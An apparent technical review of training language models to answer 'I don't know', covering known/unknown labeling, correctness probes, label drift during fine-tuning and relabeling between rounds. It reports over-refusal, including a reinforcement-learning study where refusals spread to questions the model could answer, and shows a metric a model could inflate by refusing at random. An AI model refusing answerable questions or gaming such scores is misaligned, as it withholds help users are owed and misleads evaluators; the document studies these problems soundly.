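# Relabeling and Probe Refitting While Training Language Models to Say "I Don't Know"

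## Known and unknown labels, correctness probes and the single labeling pass

A large language model answers factual questions from what training stored in its parameters, and it tends to produce a fluent answer whether or not it is right. Researchers call the confident wrong answers hallucinations. One remedy is refusal training, in which developers fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples) to answer the questions it can get right and reply "I don't know" to the others. Many papers call this reply abstention. Refusal in this sense is unrelated to turning down dangerous requests.

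The right examples for training a model to say "I don't know" depend on which questions that model can answer. Developers can't tell this from the wording of the questions, so they run the model on questions with an answer key, grade its answers, and label each question known or unknown. Some also fit a correctness probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. Both the labels and the probe are based on the model as it was when measured, so they may become inaccurate once fine-tuning changes it.

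### The R-Tuning recipe

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simplest procedure, refusal-aware instruction tuning. The starting model answers every training question once, and a program compares each answer with the key. Questions the model got right keep the correct answer as their training target. For the rest, the developers replace the target with "I don't know" or a similar phrase. They then fine-tune the model once on the combined set.

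Replacing the answer with a refusal is the paper's variant, R-Tuning-R. The main version keeps the correct answer in every target and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it, because replacement discards usable answers and lets the model give an answer or a refusal but not both. Two later papers on reinforcement learning for refusal, *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), use the replacement version as a baseline and call it R-Tuning.

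On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, LLaMA-7B trained by replacement answered 44% of the test questions from familiar domains and got 86% of those right. After ordinary fine-tuning, the same model answered every question and got 64% right. Replacement training thus produced correct answers to only about 38% of all the questions (0.44 × 0.86), so the refusals removed many correct answers along with the wrong ones. The model had also scored about 38% before any fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore enabled it to answer many questions that a labeling pass on the starting model would have marked unknown, which is an early hint that labels can go out of date.

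### Turning a correctness rate into a label

One answer per question is a coarse test, since a model sampled twice can be right once and wrong once. Most later methods sample N answers and use the fraction that are correct, k/N, as the question's correctness rate, or expected accuracy. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) was an early paper to use this rate as a training signal. Its multi-sample variant had the best honesty score of the methods the paper compared, but it also refused a small portion of known questions.

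The usual labeling rule then compares this rate with a threshold τ. A question is known if at least a share τ of its sampled answers is correct, and unknown otherwise. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, describe refusal training in general as using this rule. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, sampled ten answers and set τ to 1.0, so a question counted as known only if all ten were correct.

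The other common rule is to label a question known if any sampled answer is correct. Wei and colleagues draw 256 answers per question and label it unknown only if all are wrong. Gao and colleagues apply the same test to the much smaller group of answers that their training method already samples for each question. This rule is equivalent to the threshold rule with τ = 1/N, the lowest threshold that still separates known from unknown questions.

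*Rejection Improves Reliability* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) sorts questions into three groups rather than two, based on how many of the model's sampled answers are correct. If all are correct, it ranks an answer above a refusal. If none is, it ranks a refusal above a wrong answer. If some are, it only ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

Take a question to which the model gives 3 correct answers in 10.

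| Rule | Result for 3 correct in 10 |
|---|---|
| All samples correct (Cheng and colleagues) | unknown |
| At least half correct | unknown |
| Any sample correct (Wei and colleagues, Gao and colleagues) | known |
| One answer only (Zhang and colleagues) | known with a chance of about 30%, if the answer is a random sample |
| Three-way split (Xu and colleagues) | correct preferred to wrong; refusal plays no part |

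A high threshold makes sense where wrong answers do serious harm, because a model that attempts this question will be wrong more often than right. The any-correct rule uses a looser definition of knowing, in which the model can produce the answer at least sometimes and training may make it do so more reliably.

The any-correct rule also depends heavily on the number of answers sampled. If the model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, ten samples include a correct answer with probability 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. With 256 samples, the probability is 92%. Thresholds in the middle of the range give noisy labels to questions near the threshold. For example, a question the model answers correctly half the time gets at least five correct answers in ten about 62% of the time, so two labeling passes over an unchanged model would disagree on the question's label 47% of the time. Any measure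 of label drift has to subtract this disagreement.

The rules conflict mostly on questions with a rate strictly between 0 and 1, which are a large minority. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) reports rates for Llama 3.2-3B, based on five answers per question graded by a second language model. The share of questions in this range was 40% in HaluEval, a general set, 31% in the medical set MedQA and 45% in the science set SciQ.

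The labels also depend on the grader. On SciQ, exact string matching gave 40% of questions a correctness rate of zero, while the language-model grader gave only 14% a rate of zero. Under the any-correct rule, switching graders would change the labels of about a quarter of the questions, even with the same model. The language-model grader was more reliable, agreeing with a human annotator on about 93% of responses in a small sample, compared with 63% to 71% for exact matching.

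The difference affected the trained models, which could attach an "I don't know" marker to an answer. The SciQ model attached the marker to 19% of its correct answers when trained with labels from exact matching, and to 3.7% when trained with labels from the better grader. A poor grader can thus cause over-refusal, in which the model refuses questions it could have answered correctly, before any drift occurs.

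### Labels without an answer key, and probes

Without an answer key, developers can label questions by self-consistency, or how often the sampled answers agree with one another. Xu and colleagues favor answering if the most common answer makes up more than half of the samples, and refusing if it makes up less. Zhang and colleagues tried ranking questions by the entropy of ten sampled answers, a measure of how scattered they are, and marking the half of the questions with the higher entropy as unsure.

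Agreement is an imperfect stand-in for correctness because it can give a question different labels even when the model's accuracy is the same. The question with 3 correct answers in 10 counts as known if the other seven samples all repeat one wrong answer, since agreement is then 7 in 10. It counts as unknown if those seven are all different, since the top answer then has only 3 votes.

A correctness probe needs no sampling once fitted. It takes the hidden state h, the vector of activations at one layer and one position in the text, computes a weighted sum w·h + b, and converts this to a probability that the answer is correct. Fitting means choosing w and b using examples with graded answers. The position can come before the answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) fitted probes at the end of the question, before the model generated anything,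 in three families of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes fitted on trivia also predicted success on other knowledge datasets. In models that sometimes replied "I don't know", that reply correlated strongly with the probe's score.

A probe can also judge a finished answer. *LUMOS* (2026) uses questions paired with correct or incorrect answers as input, fits a probe at each layer, and keeps the one that does best on held-out data.

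Probes are usually evaluated by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one; 0.5 is chance. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.881 for predicting whether a model's first attempt at a coding task will pass its tests. Prompt length alone gives 0.657, so a probe may be relying partly on simple cues to difficulty. Every probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one version of the model, and a frozen probe keeps those weights while training changes the activations it takes as input.

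### Training on pairs and on groups

Fine-tuning on fixed targets is one way to use the labels. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses pairs: for each question, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. It compares the model in training, π, with a fixed reference copy, π_ref, and minimizes

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] ),

where σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. The effect is to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. For a known question, Cheng and colleagues prefer a correct answer to "I don't know"; for an unknown one, they prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer. A wrong label can therefore teach refusal where the model should answer.

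Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model produces several responses to the same question, called rollouts, and a grader gives each a reward r. The advantage of a rollout is (r − mean)/(standard deviation), using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and the update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely. If all rollouts in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing about that question. Because the rollouts are recent and already graded, each group also provides a rough estimate of how often the model currently answers the question correctly.

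### Outcome rates and two summary scores

After training, every test response is correct, refused or wrong, and T, U and F are the shares of each. These shares don't measure over-refusal, because a refusal contains no answer to grade. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, therefore ask the refused questions again with a prompt that removes the option to refuse. If the model then answers correctly, the refusal was needless.

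Comparing two models calls for a single number, and the literature has several. Xu and colleagues proposed Rely, which in the notation of Gao and colleagues is

Rely = (1 − U)(1 − F) + U × T.

As a model goes from answering nearly everything to refusing a lot, its score shifts from depending mostly on avoiding wrong answers to depending mostly on how many correct answers remain.

Gao and colleagues report figures for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. With prompting alone, the model had T = 0.387, U = 0.060 and F = 0.553. After R-Tuning, it had T = 0.248, U = 0.568 and F = 0.184. Its Rely score rose from 0.443 to 0.432 × 0.816 + 0.568 × 0.248 = 0.493, even though training removed more than a third of the correct answers along with two thirds of the wrong ones.

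Because T + U + F = 1, the formula reduces to T + U(1 − U), where the second term is a bonus for refusing. The bonus is largest when the model refuses half of the questions, regardless of which ones. In the example, T fell by 0.139 but the bonus rose by 0.189, so Rely rose by 0.050. A model that answers 40% of questions correctly and 60% incorrectly could raise its Rely from 0.40 to 0.45 by refusing a random half of them.

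Zhu and colleagues criticize the Rely score on related grounds. They construct two models that both answer 30% of the questions correctly. The first answers 20% incorrectly and the second only 15%, yet the first gets a slightly higher score, 0.55 against 0.548.

Their alternative, the Truthful Helpfulness Score, measures the trained model against the starting model. They plot each model as a point with its correct rate on one axis and its wrong rate on the other, and define the score through the area between the two points and the origin. Written out, with T₀ and F₀ for the starting model, it comes to

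THS = T − F × T₀/F₀.

The starting model scores 0, and so does any model that only refuses at random, because its correct and wrong answers fall by the same proportion. A negative score means the ratio of correct to wrong answers fell. For the R-Tuning example, the score is 0.248 − 0.184 × 0.387/0.553, or about 0.12, so refusals replaced a larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones.

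The ratio T₀/F₀ acts as the penalty for a wrong answer, and it varies with the starting model. It is 1.2 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 2.0 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, based on the accuracies Zhu and colleagues measured on the trivia set TriviaQA. The score is therefore useful for comparing methods that start from the same model but is a poor guide across different models.

### What one pass cost in 2024

Cheng and colleagues' work is old for this field, but it documents a single labeling pass in full. They sampled ten answers from Llama-2-7b-chat to each of 87,622 TriviaQA training questions and graded each answer by checking whether it contained the answer key's answer. This method agrees with human graders about 90% of the time on this dataset. The training target was one of the model's own correct answers for known questions and the same refusal sentence for every unknown one.

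Of the 11,313 test questions, the starting model knew 45.05%, meaning that it answered them correctly ten times out of ten. After fine-tuning, the model answered 28.57% of all questions correctly and 6.00% wrongly, and refused the remaining 65.43%. It refused known questions amounting to 19.24% of the test set, or more than two in five of the questions the starting model knew.

Zhu and colleagues cite these figures as a fall in accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57%, which understates the loss. The first figure leaves out every question the starting model got right only some of the time, and their own test of the same model on TriviaQA gave an accuracy of 54.0%. The two papers used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but accuracy probably fell by closer to 25 points than 16.

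The strict threshold explains some of the over-refusal. When Cheng and colleagues lowered the threshold, the trained model gave more correct answers and refused fewer unknown questions. DPO also helped. After fine-tuning on half of the data and then preference training on the other half, correct answers came to 39.30%. Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the remaining over-refusal to labels that become outdated during training.

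In another experiment that bears on this explanation, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on labels made with two other models of similar size. Correct answers dropped from 28.57% to 18.35% with Mistral-7B's labels and 8.85% with Baichuan2-7B's. The other models' label sets contained more unknown questions, which by itself pushes a model toward refusal, so the mismatch between labels and model cannot explain the whole drop. The result still favors labels made with the model being trained, but after some fine-tuning that model differs slightly from the one that produced them.

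Developers who want to keep the labels or the probe current as the model changes must decide how often to measure again. They also need to know whether repeated labeling and training converges, since each round of training alters the model that the next labeling pass will measure. Labeling can also take a lot of compute, as a single pass over one trivia set required 876,000 answers, so developers need to know what extra passes add over one.

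## Measuring how far the labels move during training

A labeling pass marks a question unknown if the starting model fails it. Fine-tuning can then make the question answerable, for instance by making a half-remembered fact easier to retrieve. If the training target stays "I don't know", the model is trained to refuse a question it could answer correctly. Zhu and colleagues call this dynamic conflict and consider it one of two main causes of over-refusal. The other is static conflict, in which very similar questions get opposite labels. Known labels can also become wrong if training damages the model's memory of a fact.

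### How fine-tuning changes what a model can recall

An early measurement came from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, who fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions. Before training, they ran each question through ten prompts with different worked examples. Each prompt produced one greedy answer, which takes the most probable word at every step, and 16 random samples. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

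- HighlyKnown (24% of questions): every greedy answer was correct.
- MaybeKnown (23%): some greedy answers were correct.
- WeaklyKnown (17%): no greedy answer was correct, but at least one sample was.
- Unknown (36%): all 170 answers were wrong.

They trained on five different mixtures of these categories and tested on questions outside the training set. Depending on the mixture and the length of training, final accuracy ranged from 0.4% to 3.2% on Unknown questions, 6.5% to 17.2% on WeaklyKnown ones, and 36.6% to 69.9% on MaybeKnown ones.

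The amount of drift therefore depends on the labeling rule. If developers label a question unknown only after 170 wrong answers, few such labels will go out of date. If they rely on one greedy answer, they also label the WeaklyKnown questions and many MaybeKnown ones unknown, and the trained model can answer a good share of those. Gekhman and colleagues also found that when they used fewer than ten prompts, the trained model got more of the Unknown questions right, so some apparent drift is only the result of using too few prompts in the first labeling pass.

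Accuracy also depends on what the training data contains. After long training on Unknown facts alone, accuracy on HighlyKnown questions was 55.8%, compared with 98.4% after training on HighlyKnown facts. Refusal targets avoid much of this damage because they don't teach new facts. When half the training set was known and half unknown, test accuracy under ordinary fine-tuning fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after long training. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model answered stayed at 61.8%, although it answered slightly fewer questions.

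Newer models behave similarly. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. Accuracy on other HighlyKnown questions peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. The drop was mainly on facts about entities whose names resembled those in the new facts. When they trained on known facts only, accuracy ended at 95.8%. Since all the held-out questions started as HighlyKnown, this is good evidence that known labels stay accurate after training on known facts, but it doesn't show how many unknown questions become answerable.

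Drift can also vary a great deal with the training recipe, so developers can't assume that drift measured under one recipe will match drift under another. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B the answers to 5,000 TriviaQA questions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on those questions from 68.0% to 87.4% but lowered it on 1,000 held-out questions from 67.2% to 54.6%. A gentler recipe kept the model's own responses, corrected the wrong answers in them, and trained only on the answer within each response. The model then reached 96.6% on the trained questions and 67.9% on the held-out ones.

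A model's judgments about what it knows don't update automatically either. Fu and colleagues asked seven models whether they could answer each question, before and after fine-tuning on facts. Accuracy rose in all seven, but in six the yes/no judgments became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-3B, the AUC of the judgment fell from 0.739 to 0.519, close to chance.

### CRaFT: forecasting drift with a trial run

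Before the real training starts, Zhu and colleagues use a five-step method, CRaFT, to try to predict which "unknown" labels will go out of date.

1. Label the starting model. On TriviaQA, the model answers each question ten times, and the correctness μ₀ is the fraction that match the answer key. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, μ₀ is the probability the model gives to the letter of the right option. This pass also records certainty, meaning how similar the ten answers are to each other or how concentrated the option probabilities are.
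2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on questions it already answers correctly and confidently, 1,000 of them by default. Zhu and colleagues call this rehearsal training. The targets are correct answers, so the copy should learn few new facts and no refusals.
3. Label the copy in the same way to get its correctness, μ₁, and compute the change Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀ for every question.
4. Remove the questions that started below the correctness threshold but rose during rehearsal (Δμ > 0). Of the remaining unknown questions, keep those with the least certain answers; of the known ones, keep those with the most certain.
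5. Set the copy aside and fine-tune the starting model on the selected questions, with four unknown questions for every known one.

The published formula for Δμ subtracts the starting model's certainty instead of its correctness. This appears to be a misprint, since the appendix describes Δμ as the difference between the two accuracies. The paper is also inconsistent about step 4. The algorithm listing keeps an unknown question only if its correctness fell, while a figure caption excludes only those whose correctness rose. The caption's version makes more sense. If a TriviaQA question has no correct answers in ten, its correctness can't fall, so the listing, read literally, would discard the clearest unknowns.

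CRaFT forecasts drift and drops the affected questions rather than relabeling them as known. It takes no measurements during the final training run. The forecast can be wrong because the trial run differs from the final one. The trial run includes no refusals, and for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA its maximum learning rate was an eighth of the final run's. *GRAIT* (2025), a follow-up with the same first author, still lists treating the training process as static among its limitations. Gao and colleagues object to fixed labels for the same reason.

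### How many labels moved

Zhu and colleagues counted the changes for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with rehearsal sets of different sizes.

| Training set | Rehearsal questions | Questions starting below 0.5 | Of these, correctness rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 200 | 5,175 | 3,318 (64%) |
| MMLU | 500 | 5,175 | 3,252 (63%) |
| MMLU | 1,000 | 5,175 | 3,571 (69%) |
| MMLU | 1,629 | 5,175 | 3,551 (69%) |
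| TriviaQA | 200 | 42,457 | 5,102 (12%) |
| TriviaQA | 1,000 | 42,457 | 5,034 (12%) |
| TriviaQA | 3,000 | 42,457 | 5,061 (12%) |
| TriviaQA | 8,000 | 42,457 | 9,553 (23%) |

The paper highlights the 69% figure for MMLU. That figure counts any rise, so it includes a question that went from 0.10 to 0.11 even though its label stayed the same. The number of labels that changed from unknown to known could be much smaller, and Zhu and colleagues don't report it.

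The other MMLU questions also give some reason for doubt. With 1,000 rehearsal questions, the probability rose on only 13% of the MMLU questions that started at 0.5 or above. Many were already near the maximum and had little room to rise, but the same pattern would appear if rehearsal had made the model less sure of every option, which raises low probabilities and lowers high ones. The model could then have kept its preferred answers and most of its labels.

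On TriviaQA, sampling noise makes label movement hard to measure, because each correctness rate comes from only ten random answers. If a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, a second set of ten answers will contain more correct ones than the first about 39% of the time, even without training. If around a third of the low-correctness questions were like this, noise alone would produce the 12% in the table. The count barely moved as the rehearsal set grew from 200 to 3,000 questions, which also suggests noise. The jump at 8,000 looks more like real drift. If the earlier counts are mostly noise, the excess at 8,000 is about 4,500 questions, or 11% of those that started below 0.5.

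### Whether removing the drifting questions helped

An ablation compares CRaFT with a version that selects by certainty but skips the drift filter. The table gives percentages of test questions, and the Truthful Helpfulness Score on a scale where 100 is perfect. The refusal rates are calculated by subtracting the percentages of correct and wrong answers from 100.

| Starting model and test | Drift filter | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Score |
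|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | no | 57.5 | 15.3 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | yes | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | no | 49.1 | 18.0 | 32.9 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | yes | 43.5 | 10.9 | 45.6 | 21.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | no | 39.7 | 31.0 | 29.3 | 13.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | yes | 43.9 | 36.4 | 19.7 | 12.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | no | 45.2 | 20.5 | 34.3 | 21.1 |
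| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | yes | 38.5 | 12.9 | 48.6 | 23.3 |

The filter raised the score in three of the four cases, but in those three the model also refused more and answered fewer questions correctly. If outdated "I don't know" targets cause over-refusal, removing them should do the opposite. The difference is larger when CRaFT is compared with plain refusal training, which selects by correctness alone. After plain training, Llama 3 refused 14.5% of MMLU questions and answered 63.9% correctly, close to the starting model's 66.8%. After CRaFT, it refused 37.1% and answered 53.3% correctly.

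The filter improved the choice of questions to refuse. On MMLU, adding it turned a net 5.7 points of wrong answers and 4.2 points of correct ones into refusals. Wrong answers thus made up 58% of the new refusals, compared with 21% of all the answers the model gave without the filter. This helps anyone who cares more about avoiding errors than about coverage. It doesn't show that over-refusal fell, and over-refusal may well have risen. Checking this would require forced answers to the refused questions, which Zhu and colleagues don't report.

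Only the Llama 2 result on MMLU fits the over-refusal explanation. The filter cut refusals by almost ten points, but it raised correct answers by 4.2 points and wrong answers by 5.4, and the score fell by half a point.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. For Llama 3 on MMLU, CRaFT scored 27.7 with 200 rehearsal questions, 28.4 with 500, 34.0 with 1,000 and 31.2 with 1,629, so its advantage over the unfiltered version ranged from 0.5 to 6.8 points. The main results use the rehearsal set size that scored best. On TriviaQA with Llama 2, the advantage was between 2 and 3 points at every size.

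The filter may also have changed the training mix on MMLU. If the threshold was 0.5, the filter removed 3,571 of the 5,175 unknown questions, leaving 1,604. A training set of 5,000 questions with the stated four-to-one ratio would need 4,000 unknowns. Either the actual mix was different or some questions were repeated, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing outdated labels.

### Separating drift from sampling noise

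If a question is labeled known when at least five of ten sampled answers are correct, a question that the model answers correctly 40% of the time will be labeled known with probability 0.367. Two independent labeling passes over the same model will therefore disagree about it with probability 2 × 0.367 × 0.633, or about 46%.

The average of this disagreement over all questions is the noise floor. Developers can estimate it by labeling the same model twice, with different random seeds but the same prompt, temperature and grader, and counting the labels that differ.

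Subtracting the floor properly requires two passes over the later model as well. Let q be the probability that a pass over the starting model labels a question known, and q′ the same probability for the later model. Two passes disagree with probability 2q(1 − q) if both are over the starting model, and 2q′(1 − q′) if both are over the later model. One pass over each disagrees with probability q(1 − q′) + q′(1 − q). Subtracting the average of the two same-model figures from this between-model figure leaves (q′ − q)². The result is 0 if the question's chance of being labeled known hasn't changed, and 1 if the question went from never being labeled known to always being labeled known.

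Over a set of questions, the estimate is

drift = D₀₁ − (D₀₀ + D₁₁)/2,

where D₀₀ and D₁₁ are the shares of labels that differ between two passes over the starting and the later model, and D₀₁ is the share that differ between the models. Suppose these come to 12%, 8% and 19%. Drift is then 19 − 10 = 9%, less than half of the raw figure. A question that moved only halfway contributes a quarter of a full change, so the result is best read as an equivalent number of complete label changes.

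Skipping the second pass over the later model can bias the estimate, because training often changes how consistent a model is. If accuracy on the question above rises from 40% to 70%, the question's chance of passing rises to 0.953 and the two models' labels disagree 62% of the time. Subtracting only the starting model's 46% disagreement with itself leaves 16%, whereas the full formula gives 34%.

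For dynamic conflict, the relevant number is how many of the questions marked unknown have become answerable. Three labeling passes are enough to estimate it, two over the starting model and one over the later model. Of the questions that the first pass labels unknown, the second might label 10% known and the third 18%. The 8-point difference is the effect of training. Without the second pass, the other 10% would also have looked like learning, when in fact some questions were labeled unknown through bad luck.

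A random sample of training questions is enough for all of these measurements. With 1,000 questions and about 20% disagreement, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a drift of five points but not of one. Every pass should use the same questions, because comparing models question by question can greatly reduce the noise that comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this "data noise" and distinguishes it from "prediction noise", which comes from sampling different answers to one question. The floor can also help decide when a loop of relabeling and training has settled.

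Sampling more answers per question lowers the floor. With 50 answers and a threshold of 25, two passes disagree about the 40% question only about 18% of the time. Labels for questions right at the threshold remain close to random, however many answers one samples. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) avoids questions near the boundary by fitting a probe to separate known from unknown questions and fine-tuning only on those farthest from the dividing plane. This should help with noise, and probably with drift too, since a small change in the model is less likely to move such questions across the boundary.

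### Reading published counts of changed answers

Change in overall accuracy is a poor measure of drift, because gains and losses cancel out. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the math model OpenR1-Qwen-7B scored 56.6% on OlympiadBench, up from 42.5% before fine-tuning. The model went from right to wrong on 9.2% of all the benchmark's questions, so it must have gone from wrong to right on another 23.3%. About a third of the questions therefore changed status, while accuracy rose by 14 points.

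Li and colleagues also saved eight checkpoints during training and counted the questions that at least one checkpoint answered correctly but the last one got wrong. These made up between 6.4% and 56.1% of each benchmark. The highest figure is from GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question, on which the final model scored 25.3%, no better than chance. Guessing independently at every checkpoint would give 65%, so guessing could explain this result without any forgetting. Guessing is less likely to explain the 15.8% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 after reinforcement learning, because those problems don't offer options to choose from.

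Greedy decoding was used to limit random variation, but it removes that variation only within a single checkpoint. When two answers are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the weights can switch the model from one to the other. Labeling the same model twice with greedy answers would give a noise floor of zero, which is too low for comparing different checkpoints.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) corrects for guessing on multiple-choice tests without repeat passes. It assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. If accuracy is a before training and a′ after, guessing alone should turn a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − a′) of the questions from right to wrong. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on a four-option test and no question improves. The formula attributes 2 of the 10 lost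 points to guessing and leaves 8. (The paper's worked example gives about 6 rather than 8, which doesn't follow from its formula.) For open-ended questions, k is so large that the correction is close to zero, but the sampling noise remains, so sets like TriviaQA still need repeat passes.

Some labels change only because the model formats its answer differently. Harmon and colleagues found that a model specialized for coding might respond to a question about US presidents with code that contained the answer, which made the answer hard to extract. Reading a sample of the changed answers should catch this. Refusal training causes a similar problem because a grader that counts "I don't know" as wrong will label every question the model now refuses as forgotten. Labels for a refusal-trained model therefore have to come from the answers it gives when it is not allowed to refuse.

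Test labels go out of date in the same way as training labels. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) sorts benchmark questions by whether the initial model answered them correctly, then tests whether the trained model stays accurate on the known ones and refuses the unknown ones. Under this scheme, the trained model is still expected to refuse an "unknown" question that it can now answer. Zhu and colleagues raise this objection to the truthfulness rate that Cheng and colleagues used. Evaluators can avoid the problem by forcing the trained model to answer and scoring its refusals against those answers.

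## Relabeling between rounds of fine-tuning or preference training

When a drift measurement shows that many labels have changed, developers can relabel the training questions with the trained model, correct the training set and train again. The labels then lag the model by at most one round. However, a model that has learned to refuse will mislabel questions it could have answered unless the labeling prompt rules out refusals.

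### One round, step by step

With an answer key at hand, a round goes as follows.

1. Sample N answers to each training question from the current model, under a prompt that does not allow refusal.
2. Grade the answers against the key, with the same grader in every round.
3. Label each question by comparing its correctness rate with the threshold τ.
4. Build the training data. For fine-tuning, a known question gets a correct answer as its target and an unknown one gets "I don't know". For DPO, each question produces one or more preference pairs.
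5. Train.
6. Evaluate on held-out questions that no round trains on. Count correct, wrong and refused responses with refusal allowed, then force answers to the refused questions to measure over-refusal.
7. Return to step 1 with the new model.

The basic preference pairs, which Cheng and colleagues use, rank a correct answer above "I don't know" for a known question and "I don't know" above a wrong answer for an unknown one. If the model also gave wrong answers to a known question, developers can add a pair that ranks the correct answer above a wrong one.

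Outdated labels should do less harm in DPO than in fine-tuning, although this is inferred from the form of the data, not measured. Suppose the model did not know the answer to a question in round one but can now give it. The old fine-tuning target, a refusal, is now wrong. The old DPO pair still ranks its two responses correctly, because a refusal is better than a wrong answer whether or not the model knows the right one. However, training on that pair can make the model more likely to refuse in general, and no pair for this question favors the correct answer until relabeling adds one.

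Preference pairs can also introduce a length bias. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), the more factual responses tended to be shorter, so DPO made the model's answers much shorter. A refusal is usually shorter than an answer with its reasoning, so if most pairs come from unknown questions, DPO may teach the model to prefer short replies. It therefore makes sense to keep pairs from known and unknown questions in balance from round to round.

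### How a refusing model confirms its own refusals

Suppose the labeling prompt in step 1 allows refusal, and the starting model can answer 600 of 1,000 training questions. Round one trains the model to refuse the other 400, but it also starts refusing 10% of the known questions, perhaps because they resemble unknown ones. In the next labeling pass, the model answers only "I don't know" to those 60, so they are labeled unknown, and round two trains the model to refuse them. If each round makes the model refuse another 10% of the remaining known questions, the known set shrinks from 600 to 540, 486 and 437 over the next three labeling passes.

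After three rounds, 163 questions that the model could answer are labeled unknown, even though its knowledge hasn't changed. A naive drift measurement would show that 27% of the known labels had moved. Refusals have also risen from 40% to 56% of the training mix, which may speed up the spread. A developer who scores the model against the new labels will find almost no over-refusal, because the labels now match the model's behavior.

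The spread can be much faster than 10% a round. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B by reinforcement learning on short factual questions. Correct answers earned a reward, wrong answers a penalty, and refusals zero. The model's first token had to be one of two, either the one that began an answer or the one that began a refusal, so they could measure the exact probability that the model would answer. They tracked 500 held-out questions on which the model was highly accurate.

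Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right. For half of the questions, ten samples with refusal allowed would contain no answers at least 92% of the time (0.992^10), and no labeling rule could recover what the model knew from those samples.

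In a control run, Che and colleagues removed the reward signal only from the questions on which the model did badly, and the median stayed at 1.000. This indicates that the refusals had spread from questions the model got wrong to questions it got right. Because they built the training mix so that answering everything would lose reward, the experiment shows that the collapse can happen, and milder mixes may produce milder versions of it.

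Restarting each round from the original model doesn't solve this problem, because the errors are in the labels. *SemiSAM-O1* (2026), a method for outlining organs in medical scans, re-initializes the model every round and trains it on labels produced by an earlier round. Its gains still leveled off, which the paper attributes to systematic errors passing from round to round through the labels.

Leaving refusals out of the count is a partial fix, because it works only while the model still attempts the question fairly often. If a model refuses five times in ten samples, answers correctly four times, and answers wrongly once, its correctness rate is 40% over all samples but 80% over its attempts. At a refusal rate of 95%, there is about a 60% chance that ten samples contain no attempt.

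### Relabeling with forced answers

A more dependable fix is to label questions using the answers the model gives when it isn't allowed to refuse. In the example, the second pass would still find about 600 known questions, because the model can still answer the 60 it has begun to refuse. Each of those 60 now produces a pair in which a correct answer is preferred to "I don't know", the response the model has started to give. Relabeling then counteracts the refusals it would otherwise have reinforced.

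The two-pass evaluation of Pan and colleagues is a good model for the procedure, though they designed it to score finished models.

In the first pass, the prompt allows the reply "UNANSWERED" and contains ten worked examples. The researchers vary how strongly it encourages refusal by changing the instruction and by using this reply in zero to six of the examples. The second pass covers only the questions the model refused. The prompt format is the same, but every example gives an answer and the instruction tells the model to always answer. A language-model grader then marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In the second pass, "not attempted" counts as incorrect.

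Pan and colleagues take one answer per question in each pass, but relabeling needs N answers per question. It is also cleaner to force answers to every question, including those the model would answer anyway. Otherwise the labels come from two different prompts, and questions the model refuses only some of the time don't clearly belong with either. Forcing answers only to the refused questions takes less compute and is probably good enough for a quick check.

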